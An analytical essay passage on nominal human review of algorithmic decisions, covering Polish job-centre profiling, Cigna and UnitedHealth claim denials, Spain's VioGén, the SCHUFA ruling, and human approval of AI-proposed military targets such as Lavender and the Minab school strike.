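The child-protection staff in Allegheny County and Colorado could read a family's records, take time over a difficult case and disagree with the score. Many organisations that put a person between an algorithm and a decision give that person much less information, time and freedom to disagree. The result is often nominal review, which satisfies the rule only on paper. More careful reviewers would miss fewer errors in a well-designed process, but they would hardly help under nominal review, because the organisation has arranged the work in a way that prevents checking.

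To have a real chance of correcting an output, a reviewer needs four things:

- time to examine the case;
- independent information, meaning evidence about the case beyond the algorithm's output;
- authority to disagree, so that the reviewer's decision replaces the output;
- no penalty for disagreeing, such as a reprimand or a missed target.

A reviewer who has three of the four may still be powerless, as when a doctor has full authority and a complete medical file but only two seconds to decide.

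The EDPS uses a similar list from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks the system creates. The EDPS says that employers have to give operators time, and that operators have agency only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. These conditions make useful review possible but do not guarantee it. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to overrule the software, but their choices were still biased against women when its advice was.

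### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk entered eight facts from a person's registration, such as age, gender and disability, and then interviewed the person at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software converted 24 data points into a score, and the score into a profile.

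The research institute HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, cites early statistics indicating that they overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Niklas does not name the source. The number may come from research using figures from 100 labour offices, done for a 2015 report he co-wrote for the Polish digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon. If so, it describes only the system's first year or so.

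Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they were worried about scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks in at least some offices therefore lacked time, authority and freedom from penalty, although they did have independent information from having just interviewed the person.

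Staff approved 99% of the tool's results, but their low opinion of it makes it unlikely that they did so on the merits. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Practice also varied between offices. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes they adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could conceivably do this without an override, by choosing whichever of the 22 answers led to the desired profile. The override rate would then understate clerks' influence.

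*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limits that lead people to rely on machines. In Poland, training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have given them more time or protected them from their managers. The clerks' review mattered more because unemployed people had no legal right to challenge the computer's result or demand that another person look at it.

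### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an article by the American newsroom ProPublica, described a faster kind of approval at Cigna, a large health insurer. It drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

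Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time. These figures come from leaked company records and a former employee, and no court has tested them. The average is the time spent on whole batches divided by the number of claims in them, so the doctors may not have looked at most of the claims at all.

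Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the procedure speeds up payment for routine tests, that it uses simple sorting technology and not AI, and that nobody is refused care, since the review takes place after treatment. That last point is true, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

Cigna's argument about simple sorting deserves more weight, because some checks take only seconds. The EDPS gives the example of an operator checking a photograph, who can confirm that it shows a person driving much faster than they can judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Checking whether a diagnosis code is on a list is similarly quick and hardly needs a doctor. But the company was denying claims on medical grounds, and whether a test was necessary can depend on the patient's history, which is in the unopened file. One patient in the article kept appealing against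 the denial of a vitamin D test until an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary.

Cigna's doctors therefore lacked time and independent information. Their formal authority was complete, since the denial needed a doctor's signature.

### What ten minutes would cost

Properly reviewing so many claims would be expensive. The table uses 300,000 denials in two months and assumes that a reviewer works 320 hours in that time and costs $100 an hour. The hours and hourly cost are illustrative round numbers, not Cigna figures.

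| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time reviewers | Total cost | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $10,000 | $0.03 |
| 10 seconds | 833 | 2.6 | $83,000 | $0.28 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 | $5 million | $16.67 |

An organisation that budgets for three reviewers when the work needs 156 has in effect decided to spend about ten seconds on each case, even if its policy calls for careful consideration. Training the reviewers would not make up the difference.

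A ten-minute review may still be worth its cost of $16.67 a claim. If a wrongful denial costs the patient $300, review breaks even when it reverses one wrongful denial in every 18 claims, ignoring any correct denials that the reviewer overturns by mistake. If reviewers catch half of the wrongful denials, about 11% of all denials have to be wrong for review to break even.

The patient benefits from the review, but the insurer pays for it. If the reviewer finds an error, the insurer also has to pay the claim. An insurer that cares only about its own costs would therefore prefer the shortest review the law allows, even when a longer one would benefit patients more than it costs. Public agencies have a similar incentive when correcting an error means paying another benefit.

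Review would take less time if reviewers spent ten seconds on every claim and ten minutes on each of the most doubtful 10%. This would take about 5,800 hours, or 18 reviewers, but the other 90% of claims would get only ten seconds each.

Agencies with too many cases to review individually can also check a sample after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS accepts this as a practical option but warns that the harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample may have no way to get their decisions corrected. It suggests checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases and using what reviewers find to update the system. An agency can learn from a sample that its software is failing one group of claimants, but most of the people affected still need their own decisions corrected.

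### Targets that punish disagreement

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns reviewers who allegedly had the relevant information but were penalized for using it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an article in the medical news site STAT, reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

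For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A case manager who thought a patient needed two more days could not grant them and stay within that margin. If the target applied to the average across all of a manager's patients, the manager would have to offset two extra days for one patient by shortening other patients' stays.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota in 2023, alleging in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need.

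In February 2025, the court let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue and dismissed the others. Under the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families could argue that a decision made by software broke the contract. At that stage the judge had to assume the families' allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that staff were punished. The 90% figure is also weak evidence of the tool's overall error rate, because the few people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not.

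An employer can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm without setting a target for agreement. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices and could override them. But management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review, according to the EDPS. Stopping to investigate a doubtful debt would have reduced the number of notices an employee issued.

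### Spain's 95% agreement

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level guides how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise it but not lower it.

Officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, published the audit in 2022 as *The External Audit of the VioGén System*. It did not have access to the Interior Ministry's internal data, so the 95% figure presumably comes from the authorities or from researchers who had that data. Officers changed about five times as large a share of results as the Polish clerks did, but in both countries staff nearly always kept the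 software's result.

This does not prove that the Spanish review is nominal, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it most of the time. Agreement is also higher in VioGén because the officer who reviews the score supplied the answers behind it. If she thinks a man is dangerous, she may record his threats as serious, and the software will then produce a high score that she has no reason to change. Her judgment has then affected the outcome without an override. A Polish clerk's judgment can affect the outcome in the same way, through the choice from the list of 22 obstacles.

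The rule that officers can only raise the level also limits overrides, but there is a good argument for it. Leaving a woman in danger without protection is usually much worse than protecting one who did not need it. If officers are not very good at spotting wrong scores, it makes sense to let them correct only the more harmful error, a score that is too low.

Deaths among women with low scores don't clearly prove rubber-stamping either. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in the New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.*, reported a judicial review of 98 killings. In 55 of them, VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. That is 56% of the killings, but about 83% of all active cases were in those two levels when the article appeared. Per case, women at the higher levels were killed roughly four times as often, even though they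 received more police protection. The two figures cover different periods, so this is a crude estimate, but it suggests that the scores carry some information. If a system puts most women in the lower levels, many deaths will occur there even if it ranks the women well.

The deaths alone do not show whether an officer could have known better. Answering that would require evidence such as how long officers spend on each case, whether they consult earlier police reports, and whether women whose scores they raise are later attacked more often. For Cigna, ProPublica had the time per claim, and in Poland, clerks described their workload and their managers. The 95% figure for VioGén comes with no comparable evidence, so it is a reason for an audit but cannot replace one.

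### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, and Green warns that this limit may encourage organisations to add a superficial human step. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in its ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how such scores work, but withheld the weights of individual factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

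The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would escape the rules because it had not refused the loan, while the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

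The ruling makes it harder for the producer of a score to avoid responsibility by pointing to a clerk at another company. It sets no percentage for "draws strongly". It concerns a score passed from one organisation to another, so it is less clear how far the reasoning applies when the same agency produces the score and makes the decision, as in the Polish job centres. Police systems such as VioGén come under a separate EU directive, which has similar restrictions.

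National courts have looked more directly at what reviewers do. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

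Such rulings are rare. In March 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority (AP) consulted on a guide to this question. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a remark that the "scarce precedents" in the EU's Court of Justice and national courts do not make the task easier. The AP therefore also drew on scientific literature, existing guidelines and its employees' experience with automated decisions.

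### The British test and the Supervisor's advice

The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful human involvement" comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may also make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. A signature alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, though the Act does not specify how much more is needed.

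The same Act made it easier to automate decisions lawfully. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without a person, unless those decisions rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Because these duties replaced a near-ban, companies have less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed each case. They still have some reason, since the duties don't apply when a person meaningfully reviews the decision.

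These tests can produce different results for the same case. A loan officer might spend ten minutes on every application, read the documents and follow the credit agency's score 97% of the time. Her involvement would probably count as meaningful under the British test. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency may still have made an automated decision, because her bank draws strongly on its score. Whether she meets the EDPS's standard of improving the system's decisions depends on the 3% of cases in which she disagrees with the score. If she is usually wrong in those cases, her review makes the bank's decisions worse.

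*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously and rigorously assessing whether human control works, because oversight could otherwise leave the people affected worse off.

The EDPS suggests several ways to make such an assessment. Outside auditors could check whether staff have enough time and whether the workplace culture encourages them to challenge the software. Two people could also judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, to show how often they disagree.

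The EDPS also recommends the method used in airport X-ray screening, where a program called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted them. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures would destroy operators' trust in a machine. Screeners know the pictures are part of the test, so a planted weapon does not suggest that the scanner is faulty. A similar program for benefit claims would have to insert believable errors into real files and remove them before anyone lost money.

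Another recommendation is "institutionalised distrust", which the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 and the EDPS summarises. Organisations would have to publish test results and say whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic. Few would willingly call their own review symbolic, but a duty to publish reviewing times and test results would not rely on them to admit it. In Poland, Panoptykon had to go to court for details of the profiling system before it could publish the scoring rules, and Cigna's reviewing times became public only through a leak.

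## Human approval of AI-selected targets in war

Armed forces also use software whose outputs take effect only after a person approves them, and these outputs may include the names of men to kill. Secrecy makes this approval much harder to study than approval by Polish clerks or American insurers. The best-known account comes from six anonymous Israeli officers, and their army denies most of what they said.

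### Autonomous weapons and systems that propose targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Its operator is at most "on the loop", meaning able to call it back if the radio link still works.

An AI system that proposes targets searches surveillance data and produces a list of people or buildings. The human in the loop is an officer, who decides which of them to strike with ordinary bombs or missiles.

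Most of the legal debate concerns autonomous weapons, although no one can agree on what the term means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The systems at issue in Gaza and Iran propose targets for officers to approve, so a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not affect them. But if officers approve whatever the software proposes, the software is in practice choosing whom to attack.

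### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions.

The wording has two gaps. It does not specify which level of judgment is appropriate, and it is a rule about design, so an operator may have no time for careful thought even if the weapon's design allows for it. The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and this exclusion arguably covers software that only ranks targets for a person to choose from.

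CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase about human judgment was unchanged from the previous directive and called it central to the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities dating from 2012.

The wording was still in force in the early summer of 2026, but the policy around it was changing. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to strike, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would put people on the loop instead. It also says that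 the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply is about current practice, while the new chapter is about the future, so they do not contradict each other. A fuller Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in early September, so the directive's wording may have changed.

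### Why "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition

Many campaigners and governments want a treaty to require meaningful human control, meaning that a person must exercise real judgment over the use of force. The British group Article 36 proposed the phrase in 2013. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a definition.

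The phrase does not specify when a person has to exercise judgment, or about what. Suppose the captain of a warship switches on a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. No sailor could approve each shot in time, but the captain chose when and where to switch the gun on, and knew there were no airliners nearby. She had control if the decision to activate a weapon is enough, but not if control requires a judgment about each target.

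Requiring a person to approve each target would therefore rule out a defensive gun that rarely endangers civilians, but would allow an officer to approve a name on a list after a few seconds. To exclude such quick approvals, a definition would have to specify what the approver must know about the target and how long they must have to consider it. Armies are reluctant to set a minimum time in advance, because the time available differs from one battle to the next. The American term "appropriate" avoids this problem by letting the level of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, but it sets no minimum.

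### Six officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, a report on a system of that name. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets.

By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

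In earlier wars the army had bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever their rank. That produced far more names than officers could investigate in the old way. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone.

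One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, he said, but later checked only that the target was a man. An assessment of how many civilians the bomb would kill came afterwards. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks.

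Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak, and that the total changed with the cut-off. When commanders demanded more targets, he said, officers lowered the cut-off, and the software began to mark police officers and civil-defence workers.

The officers disagree about the timing. One, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that permission to rely on the lists came about two weeks in, and that some weeks later tens of thousands of names went into the software that tracked people to their homes. People recalling a chaotic period may misplace dates, but the difference affects how many of the 37,000 the army could have bombed based on Lavender's output.

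### The army's denial and the evidence from elsewhere

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

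The army's denial that any such AI exists is the easiest of its claims to test. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The Conversation also contrasts the denial with a 2021 Jerusalem Post report on the use of machine learning to produce targets. The army may have stopped using the earlier system, or may mean something narrower by "predict", but it clearly had software of this general kind before the war. The lecturer also said that humans make the final decisions.

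It is harder to establish what those people actually did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts at least partly consistent. In both, software assembles information about suspected militants and a person acts on it before any strike. The accounts differ on whether that person analyses the evidence or only confirms the result. The army's statement mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe their practice. Both could be accurate if officers were required to examine each target but routinely did not, which would make the review nominal.

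| Claim | Israeli army's position | Support beyond the six officers |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates people by likelihood of being militants | Denied | 2023 lecture, 2021 press report |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Not a list of people it may attack | None cited |
| About 10% wrongly marked | Gives no error rate | None cited |
| About 20 seconds per target, checking only sex | Directives require independent examination | None cited |

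Wide press coverage added no witnesses. The Guardian's article drew on the same six officers, because Abraham's outlets shared their accounts with the paper before publication. Fortune (2024) noted that none of the six is named and that it could not verify the story. Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which supports the concern about errors but does not confirm how long officers spent on each name. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army gives outsiders access to its systems.

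### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

If the officers' figures are right, approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The table compares that with slower reviews, assuming 100 analysts who each work ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 37 |

One officer told Abraham that in war there is no time to incriminate every target. A full investigation of each person could well take longer than an hour, but a ten-minute check of each name would have taken 100 analysts less than a week. B. checked dozens of names a day, which at 20 seconds each takes well under an hour. Some officers also said they did not want to use manpower on junior militants, so the short check seems to have reflected priorities as much as a lack of time.

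An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This figure is illustrative and does not count deaths, because Abraham does not report how many of the marked people the army attacked. The 10% also comes from one sample. If that sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 14% because of chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

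The error rate probably also changed with the cut-off. Suppose a strict cut-off marks 25,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Under pressure for more targets, the army lowers the cut-off and adds 12,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, 30% of them wrongly. The list now contains 37,000 names, and 6,100 of them, about one in six, are errors. The officers do not say which cut-off the army used when it drew the sample. If it was a strict one, the sample's 10% error rate understates the errors on the longest list.

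The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, so what counted as an error depended on how affiliation was defined. One officer asked Abraham whether it should include somebody who helps the group without a salary, or who left it years ago. Another said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software that learns from such examples will mark more people like them, and an analyst who shares the loose definition will count those selections as correct. The laws of war use a narrower definition. According to the IDF's own statement, a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly takes part in hostilities.

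### What a check for men can catch

The officers said that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman marked as a target was almost certainly an error. Listening for a male or female voice would catch the case in which a militant had given his phone to his wife. Because this check would hardly ever remove a correct name, it would reduce errors even if it caught very few.

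Checking that the target is male cannot catch an error when the person wrongly marked is a man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army then bombed that person in his house with his family. The check also misses police officers, male relatives of militants and men who share a militant's name and nickname, and it would probably miss a teenage boy. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove about 370 names and leave 3,330, a detection rate of 10% however carefully the officer listened.

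A proper review would have wrongly cleared some militants. Across 37,000 names, the weaker reviewer from the earlier arithmetic, who overrules 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, would remove 1,110 people whom the software had wrongly marked and 3,330 actual militants. This is worthwhile if killing a man who is not a militant is more than three times as bad as leaving a junior militant alive for now.

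The officers' own remarks suggest that it is. One of them called the junior militants "garbage targets" and said he was surprised to have to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier. Mistakenly sparing a militant at home would also spare his family. A defender of the policy could answer that thousands of surviving fighters would go on to kill Israeli soldiers and prolong the war. Even so, a commander who allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant had already put a high value on killing him. No reviewer made that judgment case by case, and it probably mattered more than the 20 seconds spent on review.

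### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths.

The American military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how the system combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, which runs inside the system, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.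 On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school in Iran as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target.

The error began years earlier, in a targeting database. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel army. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times, a wall separated the building from the compound by 2016. The school also had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg account of an internal Pentagon investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which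 continued to list the site as military.

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. The error did start there, and a planning team using the same database without Maven could have chosen the same building. But according to the Bloomberg account, Maven also recommended the site as a target, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of that account, reports that some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, the staff were counting on a check that the software did not perform, and they took the absence of a warning as a sign that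 the target was sound. This is the omission form of automation bias.

Speed may have contributed too. Attacking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds on average, but planners may have prepared many of them in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone studied the school. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that cuts had left fewer staff working to protect civilians. Political and military leaders made both decisions.

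Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation, and the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Proof that somebody approved the strike would not show that the approval was a real check. An officer who spent an hour with the main database would have found the same false label, but might have noticed the playground after two minutes with a recent satellite image.

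A UN-backed fact-finding mission said in a non-binding report that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. The finding is about the conduct of the United States and does not depend on whether software or a person first proposed the school as a target.

### The case for AI in targeting

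Supporters of these tools argue that they can make attacks more accurate. RUSI accepts that AI could improve military targeting, but judges that the Israeli army used it more for speed than for accuracy. Officer B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everybody in his unit had lost people on 7 October.

Minab supports part of the case. Software could compare every entry in a target database with recent images and public websites, which no human staff could do for thousands of sites in a few weeks. A tool that did this might have flagged the school. According to the Bloomberg account, after the strike Palantir built tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

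Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the newspaper that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets his drones look for, because the rest are camouflaged. Neither figure measures the danger to civilians, because missing a camouflaged tank is a different error from mistaking a school for a barracks.

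A lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer wrongful attacks. If analysts alone propose 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, there are 100 wrong targets. If a tool halves the error rate and triples the number of targets, there are 150. Anyone who claims that AI has made a campaign more careful needs to give the error rate, the number of targets, and the number of civilians killed for each target.

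Armies could test the claim without waiting for a war by assembling past cases in which the truth later became known, including schools and clinics that databases had listed as military sites. To learn whether analysts and software together do better than either alone, they could have some analysts judge the cases unaided and others judge them with the software, under the same realistic time limits, and compare both groups with the software alone. They could also plant stale entries among the real ones, as airports plant false weapons in X-ray images, to measure how often reviewers notice them.

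Results from actual strikes are harder to use because of the same selective labels problem that affects studies of bail decisions. An army may never investigate who was in a house it bombed, and it rarely learns whether a man it decided not to attack was a militant. But by the officers' account, the Israeli army did check several hundred of Lavender's names before relying on the system. It could have drawn a second sample from the names officers had already approved and had other analysts investigate each person from the raw intelligence. The difference between the two error rates would have measured how much the 20-second check reduced errors.

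## Other reasons for requiring a human, and who takes the blame

Some people would want an officer rather than software to decide whom an army kills, even if the officer made just as many mistakes. A defender of human-oversight mandates can therefore accept most of the evidence on error rates and still support them, by arguing that accuracy was never their only purpose.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play. They criticize lawmakers for rarely specifying which role they have in mind, because nobody can then tell whether adding the person has worked. The table lists the roles, and its last column, which is not from the article, describes what remains of each one under nominal review.

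| Role | Purpose | What remains under nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and decisions that do not suit the particular case | Nothing |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Nothing, unless the person can also halt the system |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Someone to pass on the software's reasons |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Politeness |
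| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Someone to blame who did not control the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that something was done, or represent human values | The appearance of both |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | A little delay |
| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | The jobs |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Help with using the system |

The strongest remaining reasons for requiring a human are delay, employment and customer service, which are not the usual arguments for an oversight law. Reviewers add little delay if they sign decisions in batches, as Cigna's doctors did. A legislature that wants to slow an agency down could cap the agency's daily decisions.

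### Dignity

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that people should not have a general right to have a person decide their case. He distrusts arguments from dignity partly because the word is vague. A 2011 survey he cites found five different meanings of it in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices.

Huq also doubts that a human decision is always the more dignified one. Someone who applies for welfare may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks them within minutes and may dislike them. A machine's impersonal judgment could be less humiliating. Huq offers no data on how applicants feel, and Green cites studies in which people found algorithmic evaluation dehumanising. Huq replies that such reactions may fade as people get used to machines. That could happen, but it is a weak reason to disregard how people feel now.

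A review in the legal journal Jotwell takes the opposite view. It argues that courts owe litigants a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what a prison term or the loss of benefits is like, and that people in "mere functionary roles" who gather data for machines do not meet that obligation. By that standard, human review in name only does not protect dignity. It may be worse than openly automating the decision, because applicants believe that somebody considered their case when nobody did.

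### The chance to be heard

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Failing to listen to people did harm on a larger scale in Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS. It sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If they did not reply, the system charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated findings wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed them. The reviewers probably had easier cases. To reach 44% with the same mix of cases, they would have had to reject about 94%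 of the false accusations, even if they upheld every true one, and few reviewers in other studies come close to that.

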